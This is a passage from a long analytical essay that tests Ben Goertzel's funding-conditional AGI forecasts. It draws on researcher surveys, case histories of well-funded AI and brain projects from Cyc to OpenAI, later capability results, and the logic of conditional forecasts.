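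The survey also had only 21 respondents. According to the respondent's blog post, 42 per cent expected AI to pass a Turing test in ten to twenty years, and 38 per cent expected it to match a third-grader in that time. He found it odd that the figure for the Turing test was higher and suggested an explanation, but the difference is about one person.

The respondents also did not represent AI researchers in general. AI Impacts considers them probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing, and Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, has noted similar selection problems in most surveys of this kind. A more conventional group, academic researchers at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, was much less optimistic. Goertzel and colleagues reported that when organisers asked them when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41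 per cent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent answered "never". Nobody asked them about money, but few of them could have thought that a small budget would bring human-level AI in ten years.

It is harder to tell how the selection affected the answers about funding. People who chose a field with hardly any money may have been unusually inclined to think they could manage without it, but may also have been unusually aware of what they could have done with a little more.

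### Who stood to gain

Goertzel was trying to raise the money his forecasts depended on. The survey's respondents also had an interest in funding. Goertzel and colleagues argued that because the respondents would benefit most from more funding, their doubts about it were "very likely sincere".

This argument is good up to a point. Researchers who want grants have a reason to say that grants work, whether or not they do, so a funder learns more from a researcher who says they don't. But it isn't obvious that these respondents would have gained from $100 billion a year. The PhD students would probably have found jobs easily. The heads of small organisations might have lost staff and influence to large companies and government laboratories. Those who feared that the money would be badly aimed presumably imagined it going to somebody else. Several recommended modest grants to many different groups,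 the arrangement most likely to fund people like themselves.

Goertzel also helped publish a survey in which his colleagues doubted the value of massive funding, and he said AGI would probably come within twenty years even if nobody increased his budget. Both weakened his case for funding, which makes it more likely that he believed his forecasts, but not that they were right. A funder would have learned most from somebody who knew the design well and had no stake in it.

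### What machine-learning researchers said later

AI Impacts has since put a related question to much larger groups of researchers, most of whom had no AGI project to finance. It asked them to look back over the past decade and imagine that the field had received only half as much of one input. How much less progress would AI have made? AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covered researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. These were the median answers:

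| Imagined change over the past decade | Progress lost, 2016 survey | Progress lost, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Half as much work on training data | 40 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Half as much funding | 40 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

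*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the questions in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, though each person answered only some of them. Respondents again judged that cheaper computing had the most effect and researcher effort the least, this time together with progress in algorithms, which had tied for first in 2016. They still thought all five inputs had contributed substantially, and Grace and colleagues took the fairly even answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

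These researchers thought that money mattered. If halving the funding would have cut progress by 35 per cent, then the full funding made progress about 1.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.65). But they didn't think money mattered most. The median respondent in 2022 thought that AI could have lost half its researchers and still made three-quarters of the progress, which is a particular problem for Goertzel because he wanted the money mostly for salaries.

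The ranking is only approximate, though. Halving the funding takes effect from the first year, whereas with slower price cuts, computers cost the same at the start but four times as much by the end as they otherwise would. The inputs also overlap, because laboratories spend their funding on researchers, computers and data. The five medians from 2022 add up to 220 per cent, so they can't be separate shares of the progress. In 2016, only 59 to 71 people answered each question. Grace and colleagues had far more respondents, but so many answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent that some had probably misunderstood the question.

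The researchers were also describing a period in which the most successful methods happened to use a lot of computing. They might have answered differently about a decade in which a design like CogPrime had worked. They were also imagining cuts to a large field, and the funding question gave the example of an average laboratory whose budget fell from $20 million a year to $10 million. Even after the cut, that laboratory would have had more than three times what Goertzel wanted in 2009. Doubling the staff of a project with three full-time employees could make an enormous difference, even though halving the staff of a field with thousands of researchers may do little harm.

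AI Impacts also did not ask about the effect of concentrating researchers on one project. A researcher could agree with Goertzel that a few dozen people achieve more on one complete system than on separate projects, and still believe that the field as a whole had enough staff.

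## What happened to projects that did get the money?

Several funders have each paid a large team to work for years on one ambitious project in AI or brain science. Japan's Fifth Generation project, Cyc and Webmind all began before Goertzel, Voss and Arel made their forecasts, and Goertzel ran Webmind. The Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI got their money while people were still making such forecasts.

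### Two bets on logic

In 1982 Japan's government and computer companies set out to build a new kind of computer. *Aim of the Project*, a statement from ICOT, the institute in charge, describes drawing logical conclusions from stored knowledge as the core of what future computers would do. The engineers planned machines that would draw many such conclusions at once. They chose to write the software using logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows.

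Ishikawa (1993) put the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. That is about $42 million a year over ten years, more than eight times Goertzel's 2010 budget even before adjusting for inflation. The engineers built five models of their parallel machine, one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

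The project ended in 1992 to very different reviews. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the engineers for showing that logic could guide the design of both machines and software, and for the enormous speed they gained from parallel processing. A New York Times article, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japan's computer industry didn't want the technology. The government was offering the software free to anyone who wanted it.

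Both reviews can be right. The engineers built roughly the machines they had designed, but fast logical inference did not turn out to be the way to make computers think. The project had enough money and plenty of focus. Focus helps a project get the full benefit of a good idea, but it also keeps the project committed to a bad one for longer. The New York Times thought it had become a liability here, because the team kept to a path that had looked wise in 1982 while the rest of the industry went elsewhere.

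The Japanese project alarmed American companies so much that they formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. In 1984 it hired Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, to build Cyc. Lenat thought computers lacked common sense, and that people would have to supply it by writing out millions of obvious facts, such as that people are smaller than houses. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it had enough of these facts.

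Lenat got almost exactly the arrangement that Goertzel later wanted. He had several dozen researchers and a patient sponsor, and for the first ten years his managers only had to report to it once or twice a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005). In 1986 he estimated that the work would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that.

*Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, gives the totals after 40 years as 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat's higher estimate of the labour was about right, but his team wrote at least 60 times as many rules as he had expected to need, and Liu found no evidence of general intelligence. The spending averaged $5 million a year, the same as in Goertzel's 2010 budget, but lasted eight times as long.

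Cyc's funding lost focus after the first decade. In 1994 the project became a company, Cycorp, which had to find customers. By 2005 it had 54 employees, and Lenat thought that perhaps half of its income paid for work in the direction Cyc needed to go. MIT Technology Review reported then that reaching his goal could easily take another two decades, which have now passed. More focused funding might have got the rules written sooner, but Cyc already had far more of them than Lenat had thought necessary. It lacked a way to get from stored facts to a system that learns by itself.

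### Webmind

Webmind is the closest case to Goertzel's later forecasts, because he designed the system and recruited the people. The company started work with outside money in early 1998. Webmind Inc. said its AI Engine would display "true human-level intelligence" when complete, and had scheduled completion for the middle of 2002.

According to his curriculum vitae, Goertzel helped raise $21 million. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week after the company closed, gives a peak staff of 130, including 60 in Brazil. By his later count, 45 people worked on AGI research. If all 45 had worked for three years, they would have contributed 135 person-years, compared with 165 in his 2010 plan for an AGI toddler and 60 in the Hong Kong draft. The true figure must be lower, because the team grew gradually. The company also spent a lot on products, such as software that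 predicted financial markets from the news.

The team wrongly thought several times that it was almost finished. During 1999 it believed real intelligence was close, but the program had become so complicated that Goertzel had the Brazilian engineers rewrite its core from scratch. In late 2000 he thought the design was complete and the team could soon start teaching the system. In early 2001 all the modules ran together for the first time, across many machines.

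The system then turned out to have hundreds of settings that affected one another, such as how speculative its reasoning should be, and nobody knew the right values. It was also hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously, and the settings were harder to tune because every experiment took so long. One engineer responded by rewriting the most important parts of the program's thinking in about 5,000 lines of code. The whole system had more than 750,000 lines, though many of them did necessary work such as communication between machines.

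The company finally failed for lack of money. An overseas media firm had agreed to invest, but it withdrew after eight months of negotiation, when the two sides were already arranging the bank transfer. A replacement deal also partly collapsed. Goertzel regretted not raising five years of funding at the start, as computer chip makers sometimes do, and he thought he could have got it in 1998 if he had known more about business.

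But his schedule had slipped well before the money ran out. He wrote that "there wasn't really any way to speed up the progress" of the thinking machine, because his team had to go partway down many dead ends to learn that they were dead ends. This was an unusually frank admission that the team was held back by what it didn't yet know, from a man who would soon make forecasts conditional on funding. He also thought the team could do it all again "pretty bloody fast" with what it now knew. He justified the later forecasts on the grounds that Webmind had already funded that learning.

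The estimates of how much work remained don't support Goertzel. In April 2001 he considered the thinking machine three-quarters finished. The Real AI Institute, which continued the work, repeated that estimate but described the team as stuck on technical problems and starting over. Two months later it had replaced about a third of the core. By 2007 Goertzel thought the next system, Novamente, was maybe 40 per cent complete. A funder in 2001 would have had to pay for a good deal more than the quarter he thought was left.

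### A human brain in ten years

In a 2009 talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram proposed to simulate all 86 billion neurons of the human brain, and their 100 trillion connections, on a supercomputer. "We can do it within 10 years," he promised, as Scientific American reported. Goertzel thought copying the brain was the slow way to AGI, but Markram's promise was much like his own in calling for a decade, a concentrated team and a sponsor.

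In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, which Markram had founded and at first directed. It eventually received €607 million of a promised €1 billion and involved about 500 scientists, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a whole human brain. It had produced detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and a set of shared computing tools. Its researchers had also built computer models of individual patients' brains, and a trial with 356 people was testing whether these could help surgeons treat epilepsy.

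Much of the funding lacked focus. In 2014 Markram and his two fellow executives cut most of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and the following year the project's board abolished the three-man executive. Laboratories had to compete for new grants in each of four phases. Some respondents to the 2009 survey of AGI researchers had worried that huge sums would turn scholars into administrators. Their worry was justified in this project, which started with 52 well-paid administrative posts, according to *Flagship Afterthoughts* (Frégnac, 2023).

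But Frégnac, who took part in the early phase, thinks management was only partly to blame. He thinks the simulation was harder than people expected because the field lacked new concepts as well as technology. He also recalls that most participants never believed they could simulate the whole brain in ten years. One outside neuroscientist told Scientific American that the project might not have got its funding without some "ridiculously ambitious goal".

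Markram also had a project under his own control, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which ran from 2005 to the end of 2024. Destexhe (2021), in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, insists that the two projects were very different in scope, so the European project's failings are not a fair measure of Markram's method. But Blue Brain had one leader and one method for almost 20 years, and employed more than 350 people over that time. According to its *Press Resources*, it modelled a total of 70 million neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

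The European Union started a graphene project under the same scheme in the same year, also with a promise of €1 billion. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Frégnac reports that the researchers delivered 60 to 70 per cent of the applications they had promised, and that 17 new companies came out of the work. Physicists had already isolated graphene in 2004 and measured its properties, so the engineers could concentrate on using it. Nobody had a comparable understanding of how neurons produce thought. The graphene project was also better organised, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is still good evidence that a large sum buys much more when the main discovery has already been made.

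### The money OpenCog did get

Nobody gave Goertzel the $25 million he asked for in 2010, and in 2020 he was still replying to critics that his work had never been funded. But OpenCog did have some steady money. Goertzel lists three grants from a Hong Kong government fund, which he and Gino Yu used to pay programmers:

| Years | Programmers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | 7 | Video-game characters controlled by OpenCog |
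| 2013–2014 | 6 | Toy robots that learn and communicate |
| 2014–2016 | 7 | Characters that talk with people about what to watch or read |

If the programmers on each grant worked full time from its first year to its last, they put in about 34 person-years, more than half of what the Hong Kong draft allowed for a complete AGI toddler. The first grant paid for the same kind of game characters that were due to reach toddler level by the end of 2012 under OpenCog's 2011 schedule, but they didn't reach it. Goertzel could fairly object that seven programmers are far fewer than 33, and that each grant required them to build a product.

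In December 2017, his new company, SingularityNET, raised a much larger sum by selling $36 million of digital tokens in about a minute, more than the whole 2010 budget. But the company was mainly meant to create an online marketplace where AI programs could sell their services to people and to one another, and only part of its effort went into AGI. Its researchers and the OpenCog developers rebuilt OpenCog as a new system, Hyperon, and released an early test version in 2024.

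In Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, an interview from late 2025, Goertzel said that the researchers who attend his AGI conferences had no "amazing product use cases", but that they now had small working demonstrations, where five years earlier they had mostly had theory. He said one group had used a logic program to steer a little robot, and his own team had a program that proposed new hypotheses from a biology database. Novamente's software had already generated biological hypotheses for the National Institutes of Health in the 2000s, so his team's program suggests slow progress over some 20 years.

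He thought such methods needed to run on a much larger scale before they would give exciting results. He may be right, since neural networks also looked unimpressive until researchers had enough computing power. But in 2010 he had wanted the money mostly for programmers' salaries. If his design only works well at enormous scale, the original budget would probably not have been enough to test it. In 2026 he was recruiting for another organisation and still had no AGI with a toddler's abilities to show investors.

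### DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind began in London in 2010 with the kind of money that Goertzel and Arel had been asking for. Its founders were Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg. Legg had once worked for Goertzel at Webmind. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled that their business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Their early funding totaled a couple of million dollars, and the founders took no salary.

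DeepMind's founders didn't promise AGI in ten years. Legg was publishing his own forecasts at the time, and he thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive around 2025, with an average estimate of 2028. Hassabis has often said that they saw DeepMind as a 20-year project.

DeepMind's first big test was Pong, the 1970s video game in which two bats hit a ball back and forth. The program received only the score and the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, with no information about what a bat or a ball was. For months it lost every game 21–0. The money was running out, and Hassabis wondered whether they were 10 or even 20 years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. By the end of 2013, DeepMind had taught the same design to play seven Atari games, and it beat a human expert at three of them.

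DeepMind's early work is the best single piece of evidence for the 2000s view. A small, determined team combined deep learning with reinforcement learning, the two ingredients Arel had named in 2009, and made them work together on a modest budget. If Hassabis's investors had demanded a commercial product in the second year, the team might have given up while its program was still losing 21–0. But the finished program played simple games, and everything DeepMind did next cost far more.

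OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with pledges of $1 billion. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, declined to give a date for human-level AI because the history of the field had been full of surprises. They expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the pledges in the next few years. In 2016 the laboratory had 52 employees and spent about $11 million, mostly on pay, which made it roughly twice the size of the project Goertzel had proposed.

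By OpenAI's later account, its founders tried in early 2017 to calculate how much computing an AGI might take, and concluded they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. They couldn't expect to get that from donors, who gave about $130 million in all. In 2019 they created a company that could take money from investors.

The funding of the two laboratories grew like this:

| Year | DeepMind | OpenAI |
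|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | About $2 million in total | |
| 2014 | Google buys it for a reported $650 million | |
| 2015 | | $1 billion pledged |
| 2016 | Loses $154 million | Spends about $11 million |
| 2017 | Loses $341 million | Spends about $30 million, a quarter of it on cloud computing |
| 2018 | Loses $572 million | |
| 2019 | Loses about $650 million | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| 2023 | | Microsoft invests a reported $10 billion more |
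| 2024 | | Raises $6.6 billion |
| 2025 | | Agrees to raise up to $40 billion |

DeepMind's losses roughly measure what Google paid to keep it going, but only through 2019, because Google then began paying DeepMind enough for its research to make it profitable. By 2019, DeepMind was costing Google about 130 times the $5 million a year that Goertzel had wanted in 2010.

OpenAI's founders had money for salaries and some of the best researchers in the world, but after a year of work they decided that they lacked compute and changed their plan. This counts against the view that salaries were the main thing missing.

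### Focus, compute and other people's ideas

No one can say how much of the two laboratories' success came from each cause, because each cause depended on the others. But what was scarce differed between their main results.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It searched through possible moves using a method that other researchers had developed for Go in the previous decade. DeepMind added neural networks that judged positions and suggested promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the others. DeepMind also had Google's computers, and the version of AlphaGo it described that January could run on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. Goertzel's team of 33 could not have paid for many experiments of that size.

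Focus mattered most for AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Hassabis said that most people had expected to wait at least another 10 or 20 years for enough data and the right algorithms. His team tried with the existing data and succeeded, which is the kind of thing Goertzel believed a determined group could do. But those data were about 150,000 protein structures that other scientists had worked out, one by one, over some 50 years. The team could also measure its success clearly by comparing each predicted shape with a real one, while a team building an AGI has no such definite target.

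OpenAI built its first GPT model, in 2018, on the transformer, which its rival Google had invented. Before then, OpenAI had divided its efforts among video games, robotics and other projects without finding a clear path to AGI. Google had more money, computers and researchers, but OpenAI committed itself to making language models larger and reached the public first with ChatGPT. Focus therefore explains part of OpenAI's success, because it helped the company exploit the transformer faster than Google did.

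DeepMind and OpenAI also started at a good time. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Thousands of researchers then moved into deep learning, and most published what they found. While the budgets of the 2000s paid for one team's discoveries, the two laboratories could use those of a whole field, which cost far more than either laboratory spent in its early years.

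### Comparing the cases

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects active in September 2020, and the four largest were Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI. All four had ambitious goals and large teams for their time, but their choice of method mattered more than their size. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project tried to simulate brains and fell far short, while DeepMind and OpenAI trained neural networks and went on to build some of the world's most capable AI.

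| Project | Money | People | Result | What ran short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | $417 million | About 100 | Fast inference machines that industry didn't want | Ideas |
| Cyc, from 1984 | $200 million | 2,000 person-years | 30 million rules, no general intelligence | Ideas, and later focus |
| Webmind, 1998–2001 | $21 million | 130, of whom 45 worked on AGI | An unfinished and very slow system that nobody had managed to tune | Know-how, then money |
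| Human Brain Project, 2013–2023 | €607 million | About 500 | Maps and tools, no whole brain | Ideas and focus |
| OpenCog grants, 2010–2016 | Pay for the programmers | 6 or 7 at a time | No AGI toddler | Money, and perhaps ideas |
| DeepMind, from 2010 | About $2 million, later hundreds of millions a year | A handful at first | Atari, AlphaGo, AlphaFold | Compute |
| OpenAI, from 2015 | $11 million in 2016, later billions a year | 52 in 2016 | The GPT models | Ideas at first, then compute |

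The last column is a judgement, and someone who likes a project's design will usually blame its funding for its failure. Webmind is the hardest to classify because it ran out of money while its system still didn't work, and no one can know what two more years of funding would have achieved.

These cases also give a distorted picture of what money does. Funders pick projects that look promising, so some of the successful ones might have done well with less. DeepMind got Google's money after its Atari program had worked, and OpenAI got its largest investments after its language models had, so progress attracted money as well as resulting from it. The choice of projects can also make money look less effective than it is, if funders are drawn to the boldest promises, as they seem to have been with the Human Brain Project.

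Failures are harder to study. Most of what outsiders know about Webmind's technology comes from Goertzel, and Cycorp was secretive about Cyc. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many groups that claimed to be working on AGI but showed no other sign of it. If some of those groups had spent a few million dollars and made no progress, there would probably be no record.

These cases don't isolate the effect of money. OpenAI had more money than Webmind, but it also had better computers, different people and 17 more years of other people's research. The cases therefore don't show how much sooner $3 million a year would have brought AGI. But Cyc had a focused team and enough money for its first decade and didn't reach AGI, so those two things aren't enough to get there in about ten years whatever the method. Goertzel's narrower claim, that his own design would have worked, could still be true, although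 the design's one well-funded trial went badly.

### How close to human level?

DeepMind turned ten in 2020 and OpenAI in December 2025, so both have had the decade that Goertzel said was enough. In 2020 DeepMind had AlphaFold, a great scientific achievement but a narrow AI. OpenAI came much closer to human-level AI in its first ten years.

At the end of 2025, AI had reached human level by some definitions and was far from it by others. In a study that year by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, people held five-minute conversations and had to choose which of two partners was human. When the choice was between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a real person, they picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time. That passes a short Turing test, though Kurzweil meant a longer, harder one. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had achieved gold-medal scores on the problems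 of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet when the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI gave AI agents real freelance projects, the best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5 per cent of them. Nilsson's test requires machines to be able to do most of the jobs people are paid for, and AI was still far from passing it.

Goertzel applied a stricter standard in the Digital Disruption interview, where he informally defined AGI as a system's ability to generalise beyond its training about as well as people can. He called the tools of late 2025 "not remotely AGI", though he thought they had made him 20 to 50 times faster at trying out research ideas.

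The best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that in October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version written for a proof-checking program. The conjecture is a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. The 2009 survey asked when AI would produce Nobel-quality science, and in mathematics, at least, it now does work of that quality.

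The same systems still make mistakes that most people wouldn't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, on repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

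Goertzel planned to build an AI with a toddler's abilities first, teach it until it had an adult's, and reach those of a Nobel-winning scientist last. AI instead reached the frontier of mathematics while it was still unreliable at interpreting pictures, which three-year-olds do well. His milestones would have been a poor guide to how close the more valuable abilities were.

By December 2026 AI could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but robots still couldn't do most manual jobs, so Nilsson's test remained unmet. Leaders of the field didn't think they had reached AGI either. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026) reported in October that Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, expected it in two to three years. Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", for an artificial agent that can do the kinds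 of mental tasks people typically can. In November he gave it a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). If it arrives at the end of 2027, DeepMind will have been working towards it for 17 years.

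## Can the forecast be tested if the money never came?

In 2009 Goertzel gave human-level AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving within ten years if someone provided about $3 million a year. Nobody provided the money, and 2019 passed without human-level AI. Whether this counts against him depends partly on what "if" means, and philosophers still disagree about that.

### Three meanings of "if"

In the simplest theory, found in logic textbooks, "If A, then B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) applies this theory to the warning "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock". If you don't touch the wire, the warning is true under this theory, even if the wire was dead.

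By the same logic, Goertzel's forecast became true when the money failed to arrive. But so did the opposite forecast, that if someone paid him there would be no human-level AI within ten years. The theory also gives absurd probabilities. Suppose a sceptic sees a 10 per cent chance that someone will pay, and only a 5 per cent chance of success if they do. The chance that the forecast is true in the textbook sense is:

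0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.905

So the sceptic would have to call the forecast 90.5 per cent likely to be true. If funders then lost interest and the chance of payment fell to 1 per cent, that figure would rise above 99 per cent. This meaning of "if" works well in mathematics but is useless for judging a forecaster.

Under a second theory, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968, you imagine touching the wire with everything else as close as possible to how it really was, and you ask whether you get a shock. On this reading Goertzel was either right or wrong even though nobody paid, but no one can observe what would have happened over the decade if somebody had.

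Indirect evidence can still settle such a question. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, I warn you that you'll get hurt if you go into a building. You stay outside and the roof collapses, so I was right. Volunteers could provide similar evidence about CogPrime if they finished the design in 2030 and saw whether it worked. But it's harder to say which imaginary past to compare with the real one. A team with $5 million a year would have seen neural networks win the image-recognition contest of 2012, and might have dropped half of Goertzel's design. If that team had then built an AGI, it's not obvious that his forecast would have been right.

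The third theory treats the forecast as a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given another. Suppose the 2010s could have gone 100 equally likely ways, and somebody paid Goertzel in ten of them. If human-level AI arrives in eight of those ten, its probability given the money is 80 per cent, whatever happens in the other 90. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed in the 1930s that a conditional statement is neither true nor false when its condition fails. On that view, the forecast did not fail, but Goertzel can't claim credit for it either.

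This is the most useful reading of the three, because a probability can be scored. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. Goertzel's forecast can be scored only if the money came. In that case, he would have scored (0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.04 for a success and (0.8 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64 for a failure, while a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25 either way.

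Even if the project had been funded, one failure would have proved little, since one in five forecasts made at 80 per cent should fail. Only a series of forecasts can show that a forecaster is badly wrong. If ten such projects were funded, the chance that two or fewer would succeed is about 1 in 13,000, assuming that 80 per cent was correct and the projects were independent. But Goertzel had one main design, and at most one trial of it.

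### "The money never came"

Before most of his deadlines had passed, Goertzel was already defending his forecasts by saying that their funding condition had not been met. In the 2008 online discussion he wrote that, as far as he could recall, every projection he had made for his own work had assumed "an adequate level of funding". He said Webmind had enjoyed good funding for a short time, but Novamente and OpenCog never had. In 2020 someone asked him about the OpenCog schedule, which had set 2021 as the latest date for human-level AGI. He answered that sizable funding had never come, and that the better-funded projects had unworkable approaches.

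The psychologist Philip Tetlock found political experts defending their failed forecasts in similar ways. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 specialists and used some of their earlier answers to calculate how much they should change their minds if events went against them. Those who were wrong changed their minds much less than that. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists some of their defences in its summary of the book: the forecast was only off on timing, it had nearly come true, or the expert had been unlucky. Others argued, as Goertzel does, that the conditions for their forecast had never been met.

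Goertzel also had a defence for errors in timing, having said in 2008 that even a fivefold error in his dates would hardly change how worthwhile he thought the work was. With this defence and the one about funding, someone can excuse a missed deadline whether or not the money came.

Nobody funded the 2010 plan. Goertzel had named the sum, the team size and the number of years in advance, so he can fairly say that the plan went untested, even though the excuse is convenient. His 2007 forecast is harder to excuse because he asked only for "enough funding", and he could say that whatever OpenCog received wasn't enough. The 2011 schedule is harder still to excuse because the developers based it on the money they expected to have, and Voss set no condition at all in 2005.

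In the same 2008 comment, Goertzel wrote that volunteers might conceivably reach the goal without funding, though he thought it would be particularly difficult. If so, money made success more likely but wasn't strictly necessary, and an unfunded failure is at least slight evidence against the design. If seven programmers in Hong Kong had built an AGI toddler, he would surely have taken it as proof that he was right, even though they were 26 people short.

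In the other half of his 2020 answer, Goertzel called his rivals' approaches unworkable. Anyone can check that claim without funding OpenCog, because it is about the rivals' methods. Their systems have since reached the frontier of mathematics. Goertzel may still be right that those methods will stop short of full AGI, but "unworkable" already looks too strong.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recommends judging a prediction by its original wording and ignoring what its author says about it later, because people who were wrong often misremember having been right. One of its case studies is a forecast much like Goertzel's, with a small team, a short deadline and a condition. In 1955 four scientists proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College studying AI. They thought a carefully chosen group could make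 "a significant advance" in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves.

The Dartmouth organisers could also have said that the conditions for their forecast were never met. They had asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and got $7,500, and people came and went during the summer instead of working together for the full two months. But nobody now blames the missing $6,000. Armstrong and colleagues point out that all the tasks in the proposal proved much harder than the organisers expected, and that researchers still hadn't completed them by 2014. When others later provide thousands of times the money and the work still takes decades, it matters little whether the original funding arrived. The same argument applies to Goertzel only if the later money went to something close enough to what he had in mind.

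### Whose project needed the money?

In 2013 Goertzel said he expected human-level AI by 2025 as long as OpenCog or a comparable project received funding. The word "comparable" is ambiguous, so he could have meant either that his own approach would succeed if somebody paid for it or that some well-funded project aimed at AGI would succeed, whatever its method.

| Reading of the 2013 statement | Did the money come? | Result at the end of 2025 |
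|---|---|---|
| OpenCog gets a full budget, such as the $80 million he requested that year | No | No verdict |
| OpenCog gets some steady funding | Yes, from Hong Kong and later through SingularityNET | Wrong |
| Any project aimed at AGI gets ample funding | Yes, many times over | Right by a short Turing test, wrong by Goertzel's own standard or Nilsson's |

Goertzel's 2020 answer suggests that a project is comparable only if he approves of its method. If so, he is back to the own-design reading, which is a reasonable choice, but he has to apply it consistently. If language models lead to AGI in a few years, he can't count that as a late confirmation of his forecast while excusing their earlier failures as somebody else's mistake.

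Armstrong and colleagues sort AI predictions into four types, and the two readings belong to different ones. The any-project reading makes the forecast a scenario, in which a certain outcome follows if certain conditions hold. The own-design reading makes it a plan, which means that anybody who carries out particular steps will reach the goal. The AGI researchers made predictions of all four types:

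| Type | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Voss, 2005: AGI in less than ten years | Ten years pass without AGI |
| Scenario | Goertzel, 2007: powerful AGI by 2020 if the field gets concerted funding | The field gets the funding and 2020 passes without AGI |
| Plan | Goertzel, 2010: an AGI toddler in about five years for $25 million | Somebody pays, he hires the team, and there is no toddler |
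| Issue or statement about the whole field | Voss, 2005: no fundamental technology remains to be invented | Researchers turn out to need a new invention |

Voss's statement about technology was one reason to expect that money would work, and people could test it even without the funding. The researchers who built today's AI needed the transformer, which was invented in 2017. Another approach might not have needed it, so this doesn't completely refute Voss. But checking the reasons behind a conditional forecast is often the best anyone can do when its condition isn't met.

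The most important of those reasons was that the remaining work was what Armstrong and colleagues call "grind", which hard work and resources are enough to finish. They contrast it with insight, which requires a new and unexpected idea. Experienced managers can often predict quite well how long grind will take, at least on projects they aren't directly involved in, but Goertzel was directly involved in his. The timing of an insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859 and was still unsolved in 2014. No one could have used a budget to predict when a proof would come.

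Another 2009 forecast has the opposite problem, because more money came than it may have assumed. Goertzel gave human-level AI a 70 per cent chance within twenty years at the funding of the time. That condition held fairly well for some years if he meant funding for his own project, but it failed completely if he meant funding for the field, because companies now spend billions of dollars a year on AI. In the second case, if human-level AI arrives in 2028, he will have been right about the date, although the field will have received far more money than his forecast assumed.

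It would be more informative if human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2029, despite the extra spending. If more money never makes human-level AI less likely, it would hardly have arrived with less. The extra money therefore can't excuse a failure, even though it can spoil a success as evidence for his forecast. The forecast could then be defended only by arguing that big budgets did harm by drawing researchers away from better ideas, as some of his colleagues had feared in 2009.

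### What an unfunded decade can teach

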